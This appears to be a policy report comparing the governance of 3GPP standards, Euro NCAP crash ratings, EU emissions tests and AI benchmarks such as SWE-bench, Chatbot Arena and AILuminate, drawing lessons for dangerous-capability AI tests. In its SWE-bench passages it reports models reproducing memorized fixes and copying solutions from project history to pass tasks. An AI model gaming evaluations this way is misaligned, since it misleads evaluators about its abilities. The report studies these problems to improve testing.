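Most of the work happens before anyone votes, when companies submit documents proposing technical solutions. Baron and colleagues collected 301,316 of these documents from the working groups' meeting records for 2005 to 2013. They found records for 96% of the meetings held by the working groups under three of the four plenary groups, and identified the company behind 89% of the documents. Two of the three authors, Gupta and Roberts, worked at Qualcomm, which had an interest in how people judged 3GPP. But the records are public, so others can repeat the count.

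Of the 492 firms that attended, nine submitted 60% of the documents and 161 submitted nothing. The ten most active firms in SA1, which describes services from the user's point of view, wrote 47% of that group's documents. In CT4, which works on protocols inside the core network, the ten most active wrote 79%. A plausible reason is that more companies have something to say about what a network should do than about the details of its protocols.

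Only 7% of the documents were rejected or withdrawn. Working groups approved 27%, sent 24% back for revision and merely noted 21%. Another 15% were never discussed, usually because the meeting ran out of time. Since the chair sets the list for discussion, a company could lose influence this way without anyone voting against it. The totals don't show whether small companies' documents fared worse than those of large ones.

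The same few companies lead the more recent counts. From 2016 to June 2024, Huawei made 95,411 contributions, Ericsson 78,046 and Nokia 54,892, according to ABI Research's *Top Three 5G 3GPP Contributors* (2024). In January 2026, MLex reported that Huawei also came first in LexisNexis's analysis of substantive technical submissions. MLex and LexisNexis have the same owner.

No company leads 3GPP on every measure. The consultancy Strategy Analytics ranked Huawei first for total contributions, Ericsson first for chairs and Nokia first for the share of documents approved, according to EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020). ABI Research later gave Huawei the highest approval rate, 39%, with Ericsson and Nokia both at 37%. On these figures, 3GPP has a small group of leading rivals, with Huawei somewhat ahead and no single company in control.

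### Qualcomm's objection to counting

Lorenzo Casaccia, the Qualcomm executive who had doubts about the three-part delivery of 5G, thinks such counts are close to worthless. In Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership*, he explains that working groups rarely accept or reject a technical document as a whole. They discuss ideas from many documents, and an editor then writes up what the members agreed. The minutes may list the original document as "noted" or "not treated" even if the group adopted its main idea. The group approves the editor's summary instead, and the editor may work for a company that contributed little.

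He gives two examples from the working group that designs the radio signal. At its May 2022 meeting, when work on a new release was beginning, the group approved 21 of 2,586 documents. These were an agenda, a meeting report and 19 letters to other groups. In March 2019, when the first 5G specifications were largely complete, it approved 103 of 2,348 documents. Of those, 96 were change requests, mostly corrections, so a company could raise its score at such a meeting by fixing many spelling mistakes.

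Some companies had also inflated their totals by splitting one proposal into several. In 2017 the radio group limited each company to one document per agenda item, and other groups later adopted similar rules. Casaccia says these limits virtually ended the practice. They also mean that a count from 2005 to 2013 is not quite comparable with one from 2016 to 2024.

The objection is convincing about approval rates. If a group can approve less than 1% of its documents at a productive meeting, the difference between Huawei's 39% and Ericsson's 37% is very weak evidence of whose ideas succeeded. The objection also weakens the case for inferring agenda control from the documents that Baron and colleagues list as never discussed. At the May 2022 meeting, 78% of documents had the status "not treated" or "available", but Casaccia says members agreed to ideas from some of them.

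It does much less to weaken the finding that a few firms write most of the proposals. Suppose the nine leading firms had split every proposal in two and nobody else had done so. Merging the halves would cut their share from 60 of every 100 documents to 30 of the remaining 70, or 43%. Splitting and editing also cannot explain why a third of the firms submitted nothing. Some of those firms may have come only to learn about standards they planned to use, which Vodafone mentioned in 2021 as a legitimate reason to attend.

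Qualcomm has its own reasons to dislike these counts. It came fourth among contributors to 5G in SESEC's account, behind Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, and it earns money by licensing patents, so it benefits if people judge companies by the quality of their ideas. Casaccia suggests comparing, for each feature, what each company proposed, and when, with what ended up in the specification. That would measure influence better than a count, but it would take an expert a long time, and the experts who know the material best tend to work for the companies involved.

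### Staff, patents and balance

Assuming an eight-hour day, Baron and colleagues estimate that delegates spent about 3.45 million hours in 3GPP working group meetings between 2005 and 2014. At 2,000 hours a year, that is more than 1,700 years of work, not counting research and drafting between meetings. Vodafone said in 2021 that the radio signal group alone could have three online sessions running at once, which means a company with one delegate would miss two of them.

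3GPP offers small members some help. A member that cannot send anyone to a meeting may ask other members to present its views, or ask the chair to introduce its documents, but the chair can refuse. No rule limits how many engineers a company sends or compensates for differences in their expertise.

Companies can also agree on a position before a meeting. According to Baron and colleagues, the economist Aija Leiponen examined in 2008 whether alliances between firms affected the chance that 3GPP would accept their change requests. The caps cover only companies with the same owner, so they do not apply to these alliances.

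Patents give companies a strong motive to do all this. If a specification includes a company's patented technique, the company can seek a license fee from every manufacturer that follows the specification. 3GPP asks members to declare such patents as early as possible, and asks its regional partners to encourage licenses on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. 3GPP sets no limit on how much of a specification one company's patents may cover. In the LexisNexis analysis, Huawei held the largest number of active, granted patent families declared relevant to 5G.

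Standards bodies often aim for balance, which means that no group of participants with similar interests, such as manufacturers, network operators or consumers, should dominate the writing of a standard. Limiting the influence of any one company is not enough to ensure this, because ten manufacturers with one vote each could still outvote everyone else on a question where all manufacturers gain at their customers' expense.

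3GPP's limits apply to corporate groups and to the location of their headquarters. 3GPP does not reserve votes or chairs for operators, small firms or the public. Industry associations can join as "market representation partners" and advise on what users need, but only individual members vote on specifications. IALA, an organization for marine navigation aids, joined as a partner in November 2025. Novamint asked in 2021 for fair representation of companies of every size and from the whole supply chain, which would be closer to full balance.

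The lack of balance between interests may matter less in 3GPP than it would elsewhere, because its large members often want different things. Operators want cheap equipment, network suppliers want to sell it, and chip makers may want license fees from both. Each has a reason to resist proposals that serve only the others. Leading AI developers compete too, but all of them could gain from a dangerous-capability test with a lenient threshold. A cap on each company's votes would do little to stop them from voting together for such a test.

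## European car tests: one revised on a timetable, one left in place

Carmakers compete with one another, as leading AI developers do, but they all save money when a test is easy to pass. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997 and regularly makes its tests harder. The New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), the European Union's laboratory test for fuel use and emissions, barely changed from the early 1990s until 2017. By then carmakers had learned to make their cars perform far better in the laboratory than on the road.

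### Who runs and pays for Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP is an association under Belgian law. *The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) lists the association's 12 members in 2015 as governments, motoring clubs, a consumer organization and a British insurers' research center, with no carmakers among them. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Euro NCAP or its members, so their account of its success is not independent, but they are frank about carmakers' early hostility. A Volvo earned four stars, then the maximum, in July 1997, five months after the first results came out and some critics said the criteria were so severe that no car could ever do so.

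Carmakers don't set the star thresholds either. The 12 people in the group that planned the ratings for 2020 onward came from Euro NCAP's staff, public bodies, motoring clubs, test laboratories and the insurers' center (Euro NCAP, 2020). The group set the thresholds using recent test results and forecasts of how new cars would perform, and Euro NCAP's board approved the plan.

What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* describes the organization as funded by its members and European governments, but carmakers also pay for some tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car pays to test it, and the nominator can be a member, the manufacturer or a third party.

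The same protocol limits a sponsor's control over the test. Euro NCAP decides which version of the car to test, normally the best-selling one with only standard safety equipment. Test cars must be chosen at random from normal production. The sponsor usually chooses the laboratory, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. If a test car turns out to have prototype parts, Euro NCAP repeats the test and applies stricter selection rules to the maker's next two models. A carmaker can't avoid a rating by refusing to pay, because a member can nominate any unrated model on sale.

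### Three years' notice, and ratings that expire

Euro NCAP updated its tests every year until 2016 and every two years after that. From 2026 it updates them every three years. Euro NCAP's roadmap, *Vision 2030*, explains that the longer cycle allows more time to develop test methods and equipment. A three-year cycle may suit cars, but it is longer than the gap between 3GPP's releases, which is already long by the standards of AI.

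Carmakers learn the general direction of a revision well in advance. Euro NCAP published the roadmap in November 2022, more than three years before the 2026 tests took effect, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. In 2018 it published detailed thresholds for the years up to 2023, but warned that it would have to confirm the later ones. By November 2025 it was already working on the 2029 revision, its secretary general, van Ratingen (2025), wrote in *Euro NCAP and the New Era of Vehicle Safety Assessment*.

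Each rating is dated and eventually expires. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), it stays valid through the end of the three-year period in which the car was tested and for the next two periods. A car rated in January 2026 therefore keeps its stars for almost nine years, and one rated in December 2028 for about six. Every 12 months the manufacturer must confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. Otherwise Euro NCAP can suspend the rating.

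Old results still circulate for a long time. In the third quarter of 2025, cars with valid ratings made up 78% of new registrations in the EU and Britain, and cars with expired ratings another 16%, according to van Ratingen's figures. Euro NCAP doesn't convert old star ratings into new ones. When it overhauled the tests in 2020, it told buyers to be careful about comparing the latest results with those of earlier years.

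### What tougher tests did to the scores

A car's score can fall sharply when only the test changes. The Fiat Punto earned five stars from Euro NCAP in 2005 but none when it was retested in 2017, the organization's first zero-star rating, as IOL reported. The newer rules required a minimum score in each of four areas, so good crash protection could no longer make up for missing safety technology. The DS3 and the Alfa Romeo Giulietta dropped to three stars in the same round, according to CarAdvice's *Euro NCAP stars fall for facelifted models*.

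Those minimums date from 2009, when Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians with a single overall one. So many cars had five stars for protecting adults that the rating no longer distinguished between them, and the press was losing interest. Van Ratingen and colleagues say the old system's inability to deal with crash-prevention technology finally forced the change.

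The old system had also let carmakers neglect pedestrians. Euro NCAP revised its pedestrian tests in 2002 to push carmakers to improve the fronts of their cars, but progress was moderate. Average scores rose markedly after 2009, when a poor pedestrian score could start to lower a car's overall star rating. EU law on pedestrian protection changed in the same year, and Euro NCAP made its engineering goals easier to reach, so the new rating doesn't explain the whole rise. But the slow progress after 2002 suggests that updating a test achieves little if firms lose nothing by doing badly on it.

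Newly designed cars do much better than old designs when the tests are revised. The table uses figures from Euro NCAP's *InReview 2025* and covers the three years in which the 2023 tests were in force.

| Year | Cars rated | Five stars | Share with five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 14 | 82% |
| 2024 | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| 2025 | 108 | 76 | 70% |

The first results under the 2026 tests look similar. Euro NCAP (2026) gave three of four cars five stars in September, and the fourth reached five only with an optional safety pack. In November nine of ten cars got five stars, according to Auto24's *Дев'ять відмінників та один невдаха* (2026).

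Euro NCAP intends this apparent saturation. Its roadmap describes a policy of raising requirements while adjusting thresholds to "keep the 5 stars within reach". That makes sense for a program meant to encourage carmakers to fit better equipment, but it would be a bad way to set the threshold for a dangerous AI capability. That threshold should depend on how much harm the model could do, not on which score developers find convenient.

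### How carmakers still influence the tests

Carmakers have no seat in the group that sets the thresholds, but they negotiate over the tests. Euro NCAP acknowledges in the roadmap that, during talks on the 2023 update, it postponed several items and sometimes softened requirements to ease the introduction of a new technology. The roadmap doesn't list the changes or name the companies that asked for them. Under 3GPP's rules, by contrast, an outsider could look up who proposed each change.

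The published plans show one softened requirement. A car can earn points for automatic braking that protects pedestrians only if its front end also does well enough in impact tests. In June 2020 Euro NCAP lowered the minimum impact-test score for this from 22 points to 18, out of a possible 36. It also extended the 2020–2021 test period by a year, a delay that the fixed timetable made easy to see but did not prevent. Euro NCAP attributed the amendments mainly to the pandemic, but gave no separate reason for the lower minimum.

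Companies also help to design tests, and some of them gain when the tests get harder. Continental and Bosch, which supply parts to carmakers, supported the German motoring club ADAC in building an inflatable target car for testing automatic braking. An insurers' group worked on a test with support from Volvo and Continental. Euro NCAP drew on this work when it added automatic braking to its ratings in 2014. A supplier can sell more braking systems if cars need them for five stars, so its interests differ from those of a carmaker trying to keep costs down. Dacia's brand director in Britain complained to Auto Express that "adding safety technology adds cost" and said customers should decide whether to pay for it.

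A published timetable also lets carmakers choose which version of the test to face. Autocar reported Euro NCAP's view that companies decide early which star rating they want under which tests, then try to start production in time. Euro NCAP tested 55 cars in 2019 but only 11 in 2020, when new tests arrived, though the pandemic must explain much of that drop. It tested a record number in 2025, just before the largest revision since 2009. Euro NCAP attributes the increase partly to the coming tests, and also to new brands and the growth of electric and hybrid cars.

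Real crashes offer some evidence that the star ratings reflect safety on the road. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite research that found cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. They also cite a study of data from six countries, which found that low-speed automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 38%.

### The emissions test that stayed the same

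The NEDC's city section dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster section in the early 1990s. In the test, a car on rollers covered 11 kilometers in about 20 minutes, at an average of 34 km/h, and accelerated more gently than most drivers do. In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, as measured by the test. The limits and the fines for exceeding them began to apply in 2012, so small reductions in laboratory emissions became worth a lot of money.

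The rules left carmakers plenty of ways to find such savings, most of them legal. They could measure a car's rolling resistance with specially prepared tires, start the test with a full battery and run it in a warm laboratory. They could then declare a CO2 figure up to 4% below the measured one.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, tracked the effect in a series of reports called *From Laboratory to Road*. It compared official CO2 figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Cars sold in 2001 emitted about 9% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory. The gap reached 38% for cars sold in 2013, 40% for 2014 and 42% for 2015 and 2016, then fell to 39% for 2017.

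Gaming caused only part of the gap. Air conditioning, for example, uses fuel on the road but was switched off in the test. But the gap widened fastest as the CO2 limits began to constrain carmakers. The economist Mathias Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021), found that carmakers met the limits through new technology and by gaming the test, rather than by selling smaller cars. He and James Sallee concluded in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021) that car buyers may even have gained on balance, because gaming was cheaper than real improvements and kept prices down, but this did not offset the harm to the climate.

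### The new tests and the new allowances

The EU replaced the NEDC with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and leaves carmakers fewer choices. It applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. The EU also introduced on-road tests, in which portable equipment measures pollutants such as nitrogen oxides while the car drives in traffic. These tests became more urgent in 2015, when US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect a laboratory test and emit less during it.

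Governments then had to decide how far a car could exceed the laboratory limit on the road. They set the allowance as a conformity factor, which multiplied the limit. In 2015 the European Commission proposed a factor of 1.6 for nitrogen oxides, while the carmakers' association, ACEA, wanted a looser one. The member states, several of them home to large car industries, settled on 2.1 at first and 1.5 later. Under the first factor, a diesel car limited to 80 milligrams per kilometer in the laboratory could emit 168 on the road, although the legal limit hadn't changed.

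A factor above 1 was partly justified, because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory. Carmakers also needed time to redesign engines developed for a different test. But Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set in law. They won in 2018, but in 2022 the EU's highest court overturned the ruling because it found that the cities had no standing to sue, which left their main argument undecided.

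Carmakers also had formal access to the discussions. EU Monitor's *Working Group on Motor Vehicles (MVWG)* lists ACEA and BMW among the members of a Commission expert group on vehicles. Membership alone doesn't show that they changed the result.

### Converting an old limit into a new one

When the EU replaced the NEDC with the WLTP as its CO2 test, it also had to convert its emissions limit, which was an average of 95 grams per kilometer on the NEDC. The same car generally scored higher on the WLTP, so keeping the figure at 95 would have made the limit much stricter, while raising it too far would have made it looser. Lawmakers needed the ratio between the two tests, and the only firms with enough data to determine it were the carmakers subject to the limit.

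During an overlap period until the end of 2020, carmakers tested cars on the WLTP, and a Commission computer program estimated what the NEDC result would have been. The NEDC figures counted toward the limit. The EU calculated each manufacturer's WLTP target for 2021 onward by multiplying the manufacturer's old target by the ratio of its average WLTP result to its average NEDC result in 2020.

In this period a high WLTP result had almost no downside for a carmaker and could get it a looser limit later. For example, a manufacturer whose cars average 100 grams on the NEDC and 116 on the WLTP might declare 121 on the WLTP.

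| | Using the measured result | Using the declared result |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the new test | 116 | 121 |
| Ratio to the old test | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Old limit of 95, converted | 110.2 | 115.0 |
| After a 15% cut for 2025 | 93.7 | 97.7 |

The manufacturer gains 4 grams of room under the 2025 limit by overstating its emissions by 5 grams. It can also report a 5-gram reduction later just by declaring the true figure.

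Some carmakers appeared to be doing this. In a paper of July 2018, the Commission reported that declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% higher than measured ones, and as much as 13% higher for some cars. It also found signs that companies had inflated the measured values, for example by turning off the system that stops the engine when the car is standing still. The EU's 2019 CO2 law therefore based the limits for 2025 and later on measured values. That removed the incentive to declare inflated values, but not the incentive to test cars in ways that made them burn more fuel.

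The Commission later set the 2025 limit at 93.6 grams, which is 15% below a starting point of about 110. A limit of 95 grams on the old test had therefore become about 110 on the new one. Nobody could tell from those two numbers alone whether the limit was now looser, stricter or the same. Anyone who converts a threshold between versions of an AI test will face the same difficulty.

### Why the timetable is not the whole explanation

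Euro NCAP is a consumer rating, so its board can change a test without asking lawmakers. A low score can hurt sales, but the car stays legal. A car that only meets the legal requirements gets no stars, according to the Dutch road safety institute SWOV. Changing the emissions test required the Commission and national governments to agree. A manufacturer that missed its CO2 limit faced fines of up to 95 euros per excess gram for every car it sold. Carmakers therefore had stronger reasons to game the emissions test and more opportunities to delay its replacement.

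The two regimes also differed in who controlled the test car. Euro NCAP takes cars at random from production, while under the NEDC manufacturers prepared their own cars and paid the testers. Random selection might have kept the laboratory results closer to those from real driving even without any revision of the driving cycle. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of regular revision from the effects of independent sampling and of keeping carmakers out of the group that sets the thresholds.

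After the WLTP replaced the NEDC, the gap between official and real CO2 emissions in Germany began to grow again. The ICCT reported in 2024 that it had risen from about 8% for cars registered in 2018 to 14% for those registered in 2022, all tested under the WLTP. Carmakers had begun to adapt to the new test within four years, which is a good argument for planning the next revision before the current one takes effect.

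Researchers could measure that gap because millions of people drive the cars and some of them record how much fuel they buy. Accident records provide a similar check on Euro NCAP's star ratings. A test of whether an AI model could help someone start an epidemic could be checked this way only after the harm it is meant to prevent had happened.

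## Public AI benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Chatbot Arena and AILuminate

Outsiders can look for faults more easily in tests of ordinary AI skills than in tests for help with bioweapons, because the makers of ordinary tests usually publish the scores and often the tasks. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix bugs in real software. OpenAI helped create it and later said it was no longer useful. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and AILuminate grades how well chatbots avoid harmful answers. In all three cases, the companies being tested have also been authors, customers or judges of the test.

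### Saturation and contamination

On a saturated test, the leading models look more alike than they are. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used language benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the gap that chance might produce on a test of n tasks:

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²), where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

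The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where statisticians would normally divide by n, so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of tasks don't look unsaturated just because they are large.

The choice between √n and n greatly affects the index. For a test with 500 tasks, on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, the index is 0.85 (high) with √n and 0.03 (low) with n. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from √n to n across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the benchmarks' order barely changed. The index is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated. If a regulator retired tests at a fixed value of the index, whoever chose the formula would largely decide when each test was retired.

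When a dangerous-capability test is saturated, testers also can't tell how far a model's abilities exceed what the tasks require. One remedy is to start with very hard tasks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends making a new benchmark hard enough that leading models score between 0.1% and 10%. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, to write questions so hard that even a model three times better would score zero. This would keep a coding benchmark useful for longer, but in a dangerous-capability test, tasks much harder than the harmful act could lead testers to judge a dangerous model safe.

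Contamination is the leaking of test answers into a model's training data. The model can then recall a solution instead of working it out, so its score overstates its ability. Inflated scores make a developer look good on a coding benchmark, but on a dangerous-capability test they make the model look more dangerous than it is and give the developer an excuse to dismiss an alarming result.

Keeping the tasks secret should reduce contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it prevents saturation. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. Saturation was more consistently linked to test size, and benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated.

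### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Each task in the original SWE-bench (2023) comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and a team of software engineers to check 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI had a safety reason to want a reliable test. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes coding ability as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for models that act on their own, under OpenAI's policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

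On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks and contamination.

OpenAI looked for faulty tasks by having at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the model had no way to determine, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description.

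These percentages amount to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest score a model could fairly get would be about 84%, which left the leading models little room to improve. But OpenAI audited only tasks that a model tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong answers. The true number of faulty tasks could be higher.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. In one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much contamination raised any model's score.

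Press (2026) disagrees that public data makes such tests invalid, pointing out that models score about 0% when a test is new, so they can't have memorized the answers. This is a good argument against dismissing every test built from public code, but it doesn't rule out memorization by models trained years later, after the tasks and their solutions had spread across the internet.

### A replacement that lasted less than five months

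OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged readers not to. Its audit of 100 random tasks found that many tests barely checked whether the code did what the task required. A model could pass one task only by reproducing a bug.

In mid-June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of solving the task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI then withdrew its own recommendation of the benchmark, this time without naming a replacement. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date as July 8. OpenAI had audited the 731 public tasks. A review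 by AI agents with a final human check found 200 of them broken, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI had something to gain from the end of SWE-bench Pro. Its coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on that test in Artificial Analysis's index and between 64 and 84 on the others. The Decoder reported that when Artificial Analysis replaced the test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8. This doesn't show that OpenAI acted out of self-interest, since outsiders had found serious faults in the test first and OpenAI explained its methods in detail. But in February OpenAI had steered other developers toward SWE-bench Pro without auditing it as thoroughly as the test it was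 replacing. An independent review beforehand could have caught the faults.

Nobody had the authority to retire SWE-bench Verified for everyone, so OpenAI could only stop using it and try to persuade others to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group, still runs the test and labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI gives its setup a version number, much as 3GPP does with specifications. In February 2026 it moved to version 2.0.0 after upgrading the tools, computing environment and token limits, and scores rose significantly although the tasks were the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group retested key models and left results from earlier versions out of its default graph.

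Developers have been less careful with the name "SWE-bench Verified". Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the rest don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The differences probably have little effect on scores, but readers were comparing results from different sets of tasks under one name.

### A published procedure for retiring benchmarks

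*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis et al., 2025) proposed a procedure for retiring benchmarks seven months before OpenAI's announcement. Its grounds for retirement include saturation, contamination, obsolete tasks and a high error rate in the answer key. The paper cites an audit that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analyzed in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge.

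Under the procedure, reviewers regularly assess whether a benchmark still works. If it doesn't, they publish a report with their reasons, the version affected, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to interpret past results. They then notify users, preferably through the channels where the benchmark first appeared. If only some tasks are faulty, reviewers can retire those and issue the rest as a new version.

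Government agencies, industry consortia and public-interest groups could also retire a benchmark, which helps when its creators have moved on or don't want to admit that it is flawed. These organizations would have to offer an appeal with a named contact and a deadline. San Joaquin and colleagues want independent experts on the review board, and they suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired safety benchmarks and require developers to update their reports on models sold in the EU.

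OpenAI's February notice included evidence and named a replacement, as the procedure requires. But it took effect immediately and provided no formal way to contest the choice of SWE-bench Pro.

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits, preferring criteria that develop through precedent, like case law. That flexibility would be risky for a dangerous-capability test. They note that developers have little reason to retire benchmarks that make their models look good, but a developer whose next model is about to cross the threshold on a dangerous-capability test would benefit from having the test declared obsolete. Letting an industry consortium decide when a test is obsolete could give the firms being tested control over that decision.

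### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

Chatbot Arena avoids ordinary saturation because its questions change every day and its scores have no maximum. Since May 2023, visitors have typed in prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and voted for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns these votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

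In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million Chatbot Arena contests, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that large developers could test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. In a sample of contests they collected from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

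Picking the best of many results inflates the score even if every version is equally good, because some get more favorable votes by chance. Singh and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

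They also found that the big developers received far more of the data. Google and OpenAI got an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) received a combined 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some developers' models much more often. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. To test whether this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

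Finally, the site's operators had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the scoring method depends on having enough contests to link every model to the others.

Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticizes, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they began the study after their own models seemed to appear too rarely.

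### The operators' reply and the new rules

Chatbot Arena's operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed much of this. It replied that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, not 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. Adding their separate figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

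The dispute over how much private testing inflates scores is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. A rough calculation gives a number in between. The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average.

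Arena also said that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. They were, but a developer who can choose between the copies benefits from that noise. New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's visitors like best. According to The Decoder, the operators defended this kind of selection as a good thing.

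The table compares the paper's five recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood by October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's later rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers still receive private results privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
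| Remove equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose models for contests fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | Public list of retired models |

Arena also now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score on the leaderboard at an early public release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

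LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now superseded, to share all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. The later rules commit Arena only to releasing "a fraction of the data" it collects.

Arena has also become a large business. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June, its paid evaluations had reached annualized revenue of $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Carmakers also pay for some Euro NCAP tests, but Euro NCAP's members are mostly governments and motoring clubs. Arena depends far more on the companies it ranks. No one has shown that this dependence changed a ranking, but it may make it harder for Arena to adopt a strict limit on private testing.

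### AILuminate tests answers, not abilities

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that companies pay to join. The consortium released a trial version, 0.5, in 2024. While producing it, its creators found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety, and they kept a list of these with whatever fixes they could make. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on version 1.0, the first to carry the name AILuminate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that they kept recording new problems even when nobody had a solution. Outsiders can use such a list to see what problems a good grade might hide.

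AILuminate sends a chatbot prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. Other AI models judge whether each answer is acceptable, and the chatbot receives one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Developers can practice on one set of prompts, but the official grade depends on a hidden set, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers. Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot compares with reference models, so MLCommons could make the test stricter or more lenient by changing the reference models while keeping the same prompts.

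Developers helped write *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025). Its contributors include people from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, as well as from universities, the research institute RAND and the European Commission's AI Office. This is a broader group than most companies assemble for their own tests, but the author list doesn't show who decided which hazards to include or where to draw the line between grades.

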